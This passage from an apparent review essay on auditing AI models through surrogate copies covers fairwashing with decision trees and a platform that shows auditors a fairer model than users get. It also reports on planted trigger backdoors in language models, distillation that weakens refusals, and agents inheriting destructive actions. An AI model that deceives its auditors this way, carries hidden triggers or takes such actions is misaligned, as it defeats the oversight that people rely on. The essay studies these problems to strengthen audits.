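Decision trees are popular surrogates because anyone can follow their questions, and readers tend to assume that the questions near the top matter most. Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, proved that this assumption can be badly wrong. In their example, a fictional bank lends to elves only if they earn more than 10 coins a month, and never lends to ogres. An accurate tree must include questions about both salary and species, but they can come in either order.

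The usual training method asks first whichever question leaves the purest groups. It measures this by Gini impurity, which for a group with an approval rate of *p* is

impurity = 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

Impurity is 0 if everyone in the group gets the same decision and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. The method averages the impurity of the groups that a question creates, weighted by group size.

In a sample of six elves and four ogres, half of each species earn enough for a loan. Splitting by salary gives an impurity of 0.24 and splitting by species gives 0.30, so the tree splits on salary first. In general, if the characteristics are independent, the tree starts with the one whose favourable value is least common. A bank that supplies the sample can move the species split to the bottom of the tree by including plenty of elves.

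The danger is greatest when a regulator asks for only the top few levels to keep the tree readable. If the example tree stops after the salary question, it approves every high earner. Its decisions still match the bank's for eight of the ten creatures, but nothing in it shows that species matters. If 90% of the sample were elves, it would match 95% of the bank's decisions.

Choosing the sample doesn't fully protect the regulator, because the bank can adjust its other criteria. If 20% of the sample are ogres and the bank uses three independent criteria, including species, it can reject every ogre, approve up to about 51% of all applicants and still keep species as the last question. Wilhelm and Zweig also consider a less extreme bank that lends to everyone with a high salary but only to elves with a medium one. If half the sample are ogres, up to half of the creatures can have medium salaries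 before species becomes the first question.

Wilhelm and Zweig acknowledge that comparing approval rates by species would immediately expose a bank that rejects every ogre. It would expose the second bank too, since the gap between the species would equal the share of creatures with medium salaries. But the regulator has to suspect discrimination by species before it can make the comparison, and a readable surrogate was attractive partly because it might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

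### What access to the model adds

Casper and colleagues object more generally to audits that rely on queries. Queries can prove that a model fails on some inputs, but not that it never fails, because it accepts far more inputs than anyone can try.

One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access who wants to show that a model ignores its users' politics can only collect conversations in which it seems to ignore them. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier to detect from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could, the model would lack the information it needed to pander. The same test on a surrogate would be much less reassuring, because the target could still have information that the surrogate lacks.

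Access to the model makes other tests possible:

- **Attacks on activations.** Instead of searching for a harmful prompt, the auditor changes the model's internal values directly. This can reveal failures that only a very unusual prompt would trigger, including backdoors.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor can use this to find out which dangerous abilities the model still has. Fine-tuning a surrogate would bring out the surrogate's abilities instead.
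- **Testing components separately.** A closed system may combine a model with filters on its inputs and outputs. From outside, an auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or a filter is catching its mistakes.

The developer's records contain evidence that is in neither the model nor a copy of it. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. Records can also show whether the developer knew about a problem and what it did in response.

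Some of the paper's evidence, however, supports surrogates. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models. According to the paper, interpretability methods are also imperfect, and thoroughly analyzing a large network remains an unsolved problem. In Liu and Yang's small stroke models, access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description. Access lets an auditor investigate more questions, but the available tools can't yet answer all of them.

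Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors could run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They also describe a proposal in which auditors would develop tests with full access to a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. A surrogate could serve as the mock version, but the evidence would still come from the real model.

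### Whether an independent auditor solves the problem

Fairwashing depends on the company deliberately choosing a flattering surrogate, which it can't do if an independent auditor trains the surrogate. But many different surrogates would still fit the target about equally well, and the auditor's training method will produce one more or less arbitrarily.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest that auditors find the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a chosen level of fidelity. If the range is wide, a single surrogate is poor evidence about the target's fairness. BAFA, the method in *Audit Me If You Can*, uses a similar range to choose which queries to send the target next.

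An independent auditor still depends on the developer for the target's answers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a platform that gives auditors a special interface connected to a fairer model than the one users get. They prove that an auditor with no other source of information can't detect the switch if the substitute passes the fairness test. Repeating questions, which helped against the random lies in Ajarra and Basu's simulation, wouldn't help here because the substitute answers consistently.

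One proposed solution is to compare the auditor's special interface with a second source that the platform can't manipulate, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly because, for instance, the auditor may have to guess users' sex from their names. If the guesses are 94.2% accurate, an honest platform will still produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. A platform that falsified a tenth of the answers would produce about 19. In a test on census data, the method detected manipulation 70% of the time when 127 of its 750 queries were used for comparisons.

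The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the guesses independently. If the platform supplies that figure, it can understate the accuracy and pass off its manipulation as ordinary error. A later revision of the paper mentions significant discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official research interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

A second source of outputs can protect a surrogate audit from a false interface. White-box access would not automatically do so, because an auditor who inspects a model's weights still needs evidence that users get the same model.

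### Surrogates as toy models

Another defence of surrogates is that they can be useful despite being inaccurate. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares them to the toy models of science, which are simple and literally false. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small objects that never collide, yet it helps people understand how gases behave.

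For Páez, understanding a system means being able to use it and to work out what would happen if something changed. A surrogate can provide this kind of understanding even if it computes its answers differently from the target. He requires that the surrogate approximate the target reasonably well and that tests with users show that people understand it. In one of his examples, researchers extracted a decision tree from a model that predicts diabetes, and study participants used the tree to identify groups at high risk.

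This is a good defence of surrogates for people who want to know what would change a decision. But Páez concedes that many surrogates can be equally accurate and that a surrogate may not use the same features as the target. This matters most for the people he calls examiners, who need to know whether a model relies on unlawful or unethical criteria. He says examiners can benefit from toy surrogates, but explains the benefits only for developers and the people the decisions affect.

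His conditions also don't exclude fairwashing. A short list of rules that agrees with the target on 90.8% of cases could easily count as a reasonable approximation, and users could understand it. It would still give them a false picture of how the target treats women.

His other two main examples are a rule list for predicting strokes and a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Both are simple models that researchers trained directly on data, not copies of a complex model. The checklist uses only age and past failures to appear in court, yet it performed about as well as random forests with 64 inputs. This is better evidence for Rudin's proposal to replace complex models than for using surrogates to explain them.

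### Direct access in 2026

Some outside evaluators now see much of what developers keep private. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey whose results METR considered weak evidence about risk.

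The access was broader later in the year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week study of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's staff examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

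The access also allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A surrogate couldn't have supplied this evidence, because a model's answers don't show how fast a company's computing power is growing or what its unreleased models can do. But most of what METR saw was outside-the-box information, and according to Lorica, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's assessment is therefore a better example of access to a developer's records than of the white-box testing that Casper and colleagues recommend.

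Other people can't fully check an audit that relies on confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. An auditor who builds a surrogate from public queries can usually publish the queries, the answers and the surrogate, so others can repeat the work.

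METR's arrangement gave Anthropic the right to redact non-public information. The European Commission has a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. As The Next Web reported that month, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

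## Whether copies match the target's answers and its uncertainty

A surrogate can match its target's answers on most inputs and still estimate the target's uncertainty poorly. Most of the evidence comes from distillation research, in which researchers could usually see the teacher model's probabilities and sometimes its weights. An outside auditor would probably get worse results without that access.

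### How often students agree with their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested distillation under conditions that should have allowed a perfect copy. Many of the student models had the same architecture as the teacher, so they had the capacity to match it exactly, and they learned from all of the teacher's probabilities. The researchers counted how often a student and its teacher ranked the same label first.

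In one easy task, the teacher was a small network that read handwritten digits. It had trained on only 200 images and was about 85% accurate. A student trained on enough of the teacher's predictions agreed with it on more than 99% of new images. The student must therefore have copied almost all of the teacher's mistakes, which an auditor needs a copy to do.

A deeper network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories was much harder to copy. Adding 50,000 computer-generated images to the training data raised the student's agreement with the teacher on new photographs, but agreement stayed below 80%. Agreement was also low in tests with another type of network, with a larger collection of photographs, and with film reviews.

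One possible reason is that the student was trained on too few of the teacher's answers to separate the right function from similar ones. But the student often failed to match the teacher even on its training images. Agreement on those images fell to 95% when the researchers added the computer-generated ones, and to 60% when they rotated, flipped and recoloured the photographs. The student with 60% agreement in training still did better on new photographs than some students with much higher training agreement. An auditor therefore shouldn't judge a surrogate by how well it reproduces the answers used to train it.

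Longer training helped only a little. For a smaller network, agreement with the teacher on the training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less, the student still copied the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement, which shows that a good copy was possible but ordinary training didn't find it.

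The auditor of a closed model can't use this method because it requires the target's weights. If the auditor knows which open model the developer fine-tuned, starting the surrogate from that model might help. Stanton and colleagues found no benefit from starting a student at the teacher's initial random weights, but that result may not apply here because fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than training from scratch does.

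The researchers also compared each teacher with students of a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with it nearly as well as its own students did. The Instagram experiment by Jagielski and colleagues had a similar result with a control model trained on ordinary labels. An auditor who reports 85% agreement should also report how well a surrogate of some other model agrees with the target, because if that figure is 83%, the auditor has learned very little specific to this target.

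### Whether accurate students are faithful ones

Accuracy is an unreliable substitute for fidelity, though it is often easier to measure because the auditor can use a public test without querying the target again. When Stanton and colleagues used a teacher and student of the same size, the student became less accurate as its agreement with the teacher rose. It had been outperforming the teacher, which it could do only by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was a group of three networks that was more accurate than any single student, accuracy and agreement rose together.

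Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a closer relationship between accuracy and agreement with the teacher when students had little data. They trained pairs of students on the same images, one on the true labels and the other on the teacher's probabilities. With a tenth of the teacher's training data, the student trained on labels was 35% accurate at sorting photographs into 100 categories, and the one trained on probabilities was 61% accurate. With all the data, the gap was 2 percentage points. Across several datasets, the students that gained the most accuracy from distillation also gained the most agreement with the teacher, though none matched it perfectly.

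The two studies can be reconciled. A student trained on little data is much less accurate than its teacher, so becoming more like the teacher makes it more accurate. Once the student is about as accurate as the teacher, it can improve without matching the teacher more closely. Auditors are usually in the first, more favourable case because they have far less data than the developer had. However, Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that much of the benefit disappeared when students learned from the teacher's top answers instead of its probabilities, especially with little data. Most auditors of language models get only text, so they would lose much of this advantage.

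Among language models that wrote out solutions to problems, a student's accuracy was only weakly related to how often it gave the same answer as its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the two measures. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on six sets of mathematics problems and from −0.32 to 0.21 on eight sets of common-sense questions. Most were too weak to distinguish from chance, and the two clear exceptions were negative.

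These correlations seem to pool students of different sizes with different teachers, and agreement fell as students got larger, so they don't show what would happen to a single surrogate as it improved. They still make it hard to defend a surrogate by pointing to its high scores.

Ramesh and colleagues also measured how many word sequences the student's written reasoning shared with the teacher's. Distilled students shared more than students fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But this similarity hardly predicted accuracy either, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01 on the mathematics problems. A student could solve a problem without following the teacher's steps.

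### Why uncertainty is harder to copy

Suppose a target model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time on each of 1,000 similar prompts. An auditor who sends each prompt once will get about 700 As and 300 Bs. A surrogate that memorises these answers will reproduce the overall frequencies, but on every prompt it will assign nearly all the probability to the one answer that was sampled, instead of splitting it 70/30 as the target does.

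Asking each prompt several times reduces the problem. A standard measure of how much a choice between two answers varies is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of A. For the target, this variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the surrogate memorises the frequencies in *k* answers to each prompt, its average variance is

surrogate's variance = target's variance × (1 − 1/*k*)

| Answers per prompt | Share of the target's variance in the surrogate | Chance that all the answers are the same |
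|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 80% | 17% |
| 20 | 95% | less than 0.1% |

With five answers, the surrogate has most of the right variance on average, but it will still be certain about one prompt in six.

Training doesn't always lead the surrogate to memorise the sampled answers. If it treats the 1,000 prompts as alike, its best fit is to give A a probability of 70% on all of them, which is correct even with one answer per prompt. But treating prompts as alike can hide differences between them. If the target gave A 90% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the others, a surrogate that couldn't tell the two groups apart would still settle on 70%, which would again match the target's overall rate but be wrong on every prompt.

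None of this is a problem when the interface returns exact probabilities, as it did in Liu and Yang's audits of stroke models.

### Variation within one student and between students

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a surrogate (the "student"). Variance within a student is how much its answers to the same prompt vary, which ideally would match the variance of the target (the "teacher"). Variance between students is how much separately trained students differ, which ideally would be zero. Cui and Pei argue that the usual practice of training on one response per prompt tends to produce too little variance within each student and too much between them.

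In the example above, if an auditor collected fresh answers for each of ten surrogates, and each surrogate memorised its own set, about seven of them would choose A on a given prompt and three would choose B. Together they would reflect the target's uncertainty quite well, even though each one alone would appear certain. Training several surrogates can recover some of the lost information, but training ten takes as many queries as asking the target each prompt ten times.

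Cui and Pei prove a general version of this result using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when a model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two answers. If the students' predictions, averaged together, have no more entropy than the teacher's, then the average student has no more entropy than the teacher. The condition already contains most of the conclusion, because the averaged predictions always have at least as much entropy as the average student. In tests on their language models, with the variety of responses as a rough substitute for entropy, the condition held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

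The language-model experiments used GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2, a smaller model derived from it, as the student. Both are tiny and old by current standards. The task was to answer biomedical questions. In one experiment, students trained on a single response per prompt gave a noticeably narrower range of answers than the teacher.

Another experiment didn't show this narrowing. Cui and Pei trained 20 students from the same starting weights on the same fixed set of teacher responses, then drew 20 new responses from each model. The students' responses varied slightly more than the teacher's. The researchers explain that their theorem doesn't apply here because the teacher's responses were fixed during training. But an auditor who saves one answer per prompt and trains on the saved set is in much the same position. So it is unclear whether narrowing is the normal result for language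 models, even very small ones.

#### What several answers add

Cui and Pei tested whether students were uncertain about the same questions as the teacher. They drew ten responses per prompt from each model, measured how much the responses differed in meaning, and calculated the R-squared between the teacher's variability and the student's across prompts. Besides training on every response, they tried two ways of combining the responses into a less noisy training signal.

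| Training method | 1 response per prompt | 3 responses | 5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on every response | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.138 |
| Averaging | not applicable | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Variance weighting | not applicable | 0.129 | 0.152 |

Training on five responses with variance weighting gave the best R-squared, 0.152, about twice that of training on one response. But this is very low, and almost the same as the 0.151 from direct fine-tuning, in which a student learned from the correct answers and saw no teacher responses. Distillation from one response therefore made the match worse than no distillation, and the five-response method only made up the loss. The directly fine-tuned student could match some of the teacher's variability because certain questions allow more varied answers than others. It may also have helped that DistilGPT2's developers had trained it to imitate GPT-2.

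Variance weighting also has a drawback for auditors, because it can pull the surrogate towards its own existing estimates. It combines the target's estimate with the surrogate's and gives more weight to whichever varies less. If the target's variance is three times the surrogate's, the surrogate's own estimate gets 75% of the weight. This makes training more stable, which may suit a company that wants a reliable small model, but an auditor wants the surrogate to reflect the target's answers even when they are noisy.

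In theory, averaging *k* noisy responses in linear regression divides the variance between students by *k*. But in the language-model test, the variance between students in how closely their answers matched the correct ones rose slightly, from 0.015 with one response to 0.017 with five.

Surrogates trained on the same answers can still differ because of their starting weights. When Cui and Pei kept the training responses fixed and added a little noise to DistilGPT2's starting weights, the resulting surrogates resembled the target and one another less. Two auditors with the same saved answers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same target. An auditor can guard against this by training several surrogates from different starting weights and trusting only the findings that recur.

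#### When the student sees only the top answer

In experiments with simple classifiers, Cui and Pei trained students on the teacher's most probable label, without its probabilities, and compared the students' average entropy on new cases with the teacher's. This comparison provides the study's clearest evidence of lost uncertainty, although Cui and Pei interpret it differently.

| Dataset | Logistic regression: teacher / student | Neural network: teacher / student |
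|---|---|---|
| Wine types | 0.125 / 0.132 | 0.024 / 0.043 |
| Breast tumours | 0.109 / 0.070 | 0.019 / 0.019 |
| Digits, small images | 0.188 / 0.179 | 0.035 / 0.044 |
| Digits, larger images | 0.233 / 0.094 | 0.027 / 0.035 |
| Forest types | 0.800 / 0.408 | 0.459 / 0.221 |

Cui and Pei conclude that the students largely preserved their teachers' uncertainty. They treat a difference in average entropy as significant only if the ranges within one standard deviation of the two averages don't overlap, and these ranges always overlapped. But a standard deviation measures how much entropy varies from case to case, not how precisely the average is known. The forest-type test had 10,000 cases, so the margin of error on each average is less than 0.01. The drop in average entropy from 0.800 to 0.408 is far too large to be explained by which cases were tested.

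The logistic-regression student for forest types was almost as accurate as its teacher (71.7% against 71.8%), but its predictions had only half the entropy. An auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference. On most of the other datasets, the teacher was nearly always certain, so there was little uncertainty to lose. The loss was large on the one task where both kinds of teacher were often unsure, which is when an auditor would most want to know the target's confidence.

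### Borrowing confidence from another model

An auditor who can't see a target's probabilities can ask the target how confident it is, but the replies are often crude. In one set of tests in 2023, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, took the answer from a closed model and the confidence from an open one. They gave Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice question and used the probability it assigned to its own answer to estimate how likely the closed model was to be right. They didn't train Llama 2 on the closed models' answers.

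The table gives the average AUC over 12 sets of questions, which here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Closed model | Its stated confidence | Llama 2's confidence | Weighted mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama 2's confidence predicted each closed model's errors better than that model's own stated confidence did, but the difference was tiny for GPT-4, the strongest of the three. Combining the two confidence scores worked better for GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 had given many answers the same confidence and Llama 2's probabilities could rank them.

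#### Shared difficulty

Llama 2's probabilities could predict the closed model's errors without revealing its hidden uncertainty. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and the target gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. A surrogate that can recognise hard questions, but has no other information about the target, would predict its errors with an AUC of 0.75, which is higher than any figure in the table. Yet an auditor couldn't use this surrogate to find out which of the hard questions the target was unsure about, or to rule out that the target was completely confident in all its wrong answers.

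Shrivastava and colleagues offer a similar explanation, suggesting that Llama 2 is good at spotting difficult questions even when it can't answer them. The larger Llama 2 model, which was the better surrogate, also tended to get the same questions right as GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

A similar problem affects direct comparisons of probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues found an R-squared of 0.66 between the log-odds of GPT-4o and a small Llama model on yes/no questions, but it was 0.42 for questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 for those whose correct answer was "false".

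More recent work also suggests that much of the signal isn't specific to the target. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict whether other language models' responses were correct. It learned from the responses of seven models and had an AUC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven. Without further training, it could also judge responses from 13 unseen models made by eight organisations. A predictor that works on unfamiliar models must rely largely on what models have in common, such as which questions are hard and what wrong answers tend to look like.

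#### Checking an agent's actions

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, tested surrogate confidence on agents, which are language models that act by writing code or sending commands to other software. Their surrogates were open models, usually Qwen3-32B, that hadn't been trained on the agents' outputs. Unlike Llama 2 in the earlier study, the surrogate reads the action that the target proposes. The researchers obtained its confidence in several ways, including these:

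- They asked the surrogate whether the action was correct and recorded the probability of "yes".
- They calculated how likely the surrogate would have been to write the same details, such as an order number or a date.
- They repeated that calculation with the user's request removed and took the difference. A detail that becomes much more likely when the surrogate can see the request is probably based on it.

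The first method is better at detecting actions that are wrong as a whole, and the other two are better at detecting wrong details.

The results depended heavily on the task. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, a larger open model predicted the target's errors with an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the target's stated confidence. Across 2,439 actions in five other sets of tasks, the surrogate's average advantage was only 0.022. In one test of software commands, the surrogate predicted the errors of three other targets better than those targets did, by 0.07 to 0.28. On another set of tasks, it only tied with targets from the same families.

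Zhao and colleagues also compared the surrogate with repeated sampling, which treats an answer as reliable if the target gives it again. Two targets repeated the same command 94% to 96% of the time, so five samples did little to identify the wrong ones. On these targets, sampling had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate. On targets whose commands varied more, sampling had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.81, and the surrogate had no clear advantage.

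A target that repeats itself is easier for an auditor to copy faithfully. The repetition shows that the target's range of answers is narrow, so a surrogate that gives the same command every time would match it. But repetition doesn't help the auditor find mistakes, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

With the second of the three methods, a high probability was sometimes a sign of error. When a task required an unusual value, the surrogate gave a common but wrong value a higher probability than the right one. An auditor can correct for this by reversing the score, but needs actions already known to be right or wrong to tell when to reverse it. The probabilities also describe what the surrogate would have written, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare them with the targets' own probabilities, which were hidden.

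Copying a target's uncertainty conflicts with catching its mistakes. A perfect copy of an overconfident target would be overconfident about the same wrong answers, so it would be poor at catching them. The open model that did so well on the programming problems was useful because its assessments of the code differed from the target's. That independence is useful to companies that want to stop bad actions before they cause harm, but an auditor shouldn't present such a model's uncertainty as the target's.

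An auditor can test more directly whether the surrogate captures the target's own uncertainty by asking the target each of several hundred questions 20 times, with the randomness left on, and comparing how often it gives each answer with the surrogate's probabilities. The two could match simply because both models are less certain on hard questions, so the auditor should compare questions that other models find about equally hard and include a control surrogate trained on a different model's answers. Twenty answers can easily misstate the target's probability on a single question by 20 percentage points, so only the pattern across many questions would be informative. If the surrogate predicts that pattern no better than the control does, its confidence is evidence about the questions rather than the target.

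## Whether copies reproduce rare failures and hidden traits

An auditor can measure a target's uncertainty with a few hundred well-chosen questions, but a rare failure may not appear even in thousands of answers. A surrogate is unlikely to learn a failure that its training data doesn't contain. However, it can acquire some of the traits that affect everything the target writes, even from answers that seem unrelated to them, especially if it started from the same model as the target.

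### How many answers an auditor needs

If a fraction *p* of the target's answers are failures, the chance that *n* independent answers include none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 answers include no failure | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |

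An auditor who sees no failures in 30,000 answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million questions a day would still fail 100 times a day. If the auditor's prompts don't resemble those of real users, the sample is also weak evidence of how often users encounter the failure.

A surrogate rarely learns a failure from a single example. One failure among 10,000 training answers barely affects the surrogate's weights, and a surrogate that memorises the example may still not learn when to repeat it. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to someone who writes in Spanish, gives a weight in pounds and asks about a child. The failure could depend on any of these details or a combination of them.

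The auditor can find out which details of a prompt cause a failure by changing one at a time and querying the target again, without a surrogate. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, 26 of 30 answers from the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated what a short piece of code does. When an investigating model renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

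In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how many examples a surrogate needs to reproduce a rare failure. They trained small Qwen models on 3,000 answers from a target that refused requests ending in the letters "tq". When the data included 60 of these refusals, the surrogates refused no more often after "tq" than after other two-letter strings. With 150, they refused 95% of the time after "tq" and 44% of the time after the others. An auditor would need about 1.5 million answers to collect 150 examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Real failures also vary more than this refusal, which used the same words every time.

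A surrogate also makes mistakes of its own. If it perfectly reproduces a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, but makes its own errors once in 1,000, only one in 11 of its failures will come from the target. In another of Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the targets refused 2% of ordinary requests and their surrogates refused 12%. An auditor may have to query the target more than once to check a suspected failure. If the target fails on a prompt 1% of the time, the auditor needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

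Surrogates copy a target's frequent mistakes better than its rare ones. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation disproportionately passed on the teacher's wrong answers, and this effect grew as the student relied more on the teacher. This would help an auditor, although the overall transfer was often small.

### Which behaviours survive imitation

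*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that training open models on ChatGPT's answers improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses, so an auditor who judged a surrogate by reading its answers could have badly overestimated how closely it matched the original.

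Those models are now very old, and later students have acquired ability as well as style. In *Imprinting* (2026), all three students of the open model Qwen3-32B outperformed their untrained versions on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The researchers also made one version of the teacher more willing to accept harm and another more inclined to avoid it, and the students shifted in the same direction as the version that taught them. With a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker, and one student, Granite-4.1-8B, behaved much the same whichever version it learned from. A surrogate's attitude to harm is therefore evidence about both the target and the model the auditor started with.

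Training can also damage safeguards that the surrogate already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. If a surrogate explains how to make a weapon, the target might still refuse the same request, because the training may have weakened the surrogate's refusals.

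*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The students refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, but in one privacy test they leaked information 5% of the time, against 22%. This comparison doesn't include the teachers, so it doesn't show which of these differences the students inherited.

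A control surrogate, trained from the same starting model on another target's answers, is useful here too. If both surrogates stop refusing requests that the starting model refused, the change is not evidence about the target.

### Hidden behaviours with a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors make a good test of surrogates because the researchers who plant them know exactly what the surrogate should reproduce.

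In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the number 86465. They then trained surrogates on these target models' responses to ordinary questions, or on number sequences they generated. Some surrogates started from the same model as the target and others from a smaller relative. The targets refused more than 98% of requests with the trigger. The table gives the average for the surrogates over four triggers.

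| What the surrogate learned from | Requests with the trigger refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 2.2% |
| Text of number sequences | 2.1% |
| Text of answers to ordinary questions | 1.3% |
| Probabilities on number sequences | 9.9% |
| Probabilities on ordinary questions | 31.0% |

The surrogates trained on text learned nothing about the backdoor, even when they started from the same model as the target. Probabilities helped because they can reveal a slight tendency to refuse that seldom affects the text a model produces. The most successful surrogate refused 85.5% of requests with one trigger. But it was trained on the target's scores for 1,000 possible tokens at each position, and the few interfaces that return log-probabilities give them for around 20 tokens at most.

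Mansurov and colleagues found that broader traits could spread through text. They trained targets on the questions of a standard test, then checked whether surrogates of those targets did better on it. On the science test ARC-Challenge, a small Qwen model scored 50.0% before training, 56.3% after learning from number sequences written by such a target, and 47.4% after learning from an ordinary target's sequences. On GPQA, a harder test, the equivalent result was 29.8% against 28.3%, a difference of only 3 questions out of 198. Most of the study's results come from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

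*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for agents. Agents distilled from an unsafe teacher became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, though they mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. A policy that depended on a trigger did not transfer, but the teacher had learned it only weakly.

#### When the data includes the trigger

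Including the trigger in the auditor's prompts can teach the surrogate a backdoor, but not necessarily the target's. Sumit and colleagues put "tq" at the end of 150 of 3,000 prompts. Their Llama targets refused every request ending in "tq" and 71% of those ending in other two-letter strings. The surrogates refused 97% of requests ending in "tq" and 6% of those with the other endings. An auditor who studied a surrogate would conclude that the trigger was very specific, when other two-letter endings usually set off the target too.

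The Gemma surrogates did not accurately reproduce where the trigger worked. Depending on the training run, the targets refused 44% to 89% of requests with "tq" in the middle, while their surrogates refused only 10% to 14%. Sumit and colleagues also trained control models on human-written answers to the same prompts, with the 150 refusals inserted. The Llama and Gemma controls learned the backdoor almost as well as the surrogates, so the surrogates could have learned it from the refusals alone.

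When none of the prompts contained the trigger, Sumit and colleagues' surrogates did not respond to it, even though they had learned from probabilities. This seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues' results, but the two studies counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only responses that began with the exact words of the planted refusal. Mansurov and colleagues found that exact matching gave a refusal rate of 0% for all their surrogates, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time in different words. Sumit and colleagues may therefore have missed some refusals.

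#### Finding an unknown trigger

In both studies, the researchers tested the surrogates with a trigger they already knew, whereas a real auditor would have to find it. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so an auditor who added a random one to each of 10,000 prompts would have about an 11% chance of including 86465. The auditor in Liu and Yang's test on stroke models had a much easier search, among 25 inputs whose meanings it knew.

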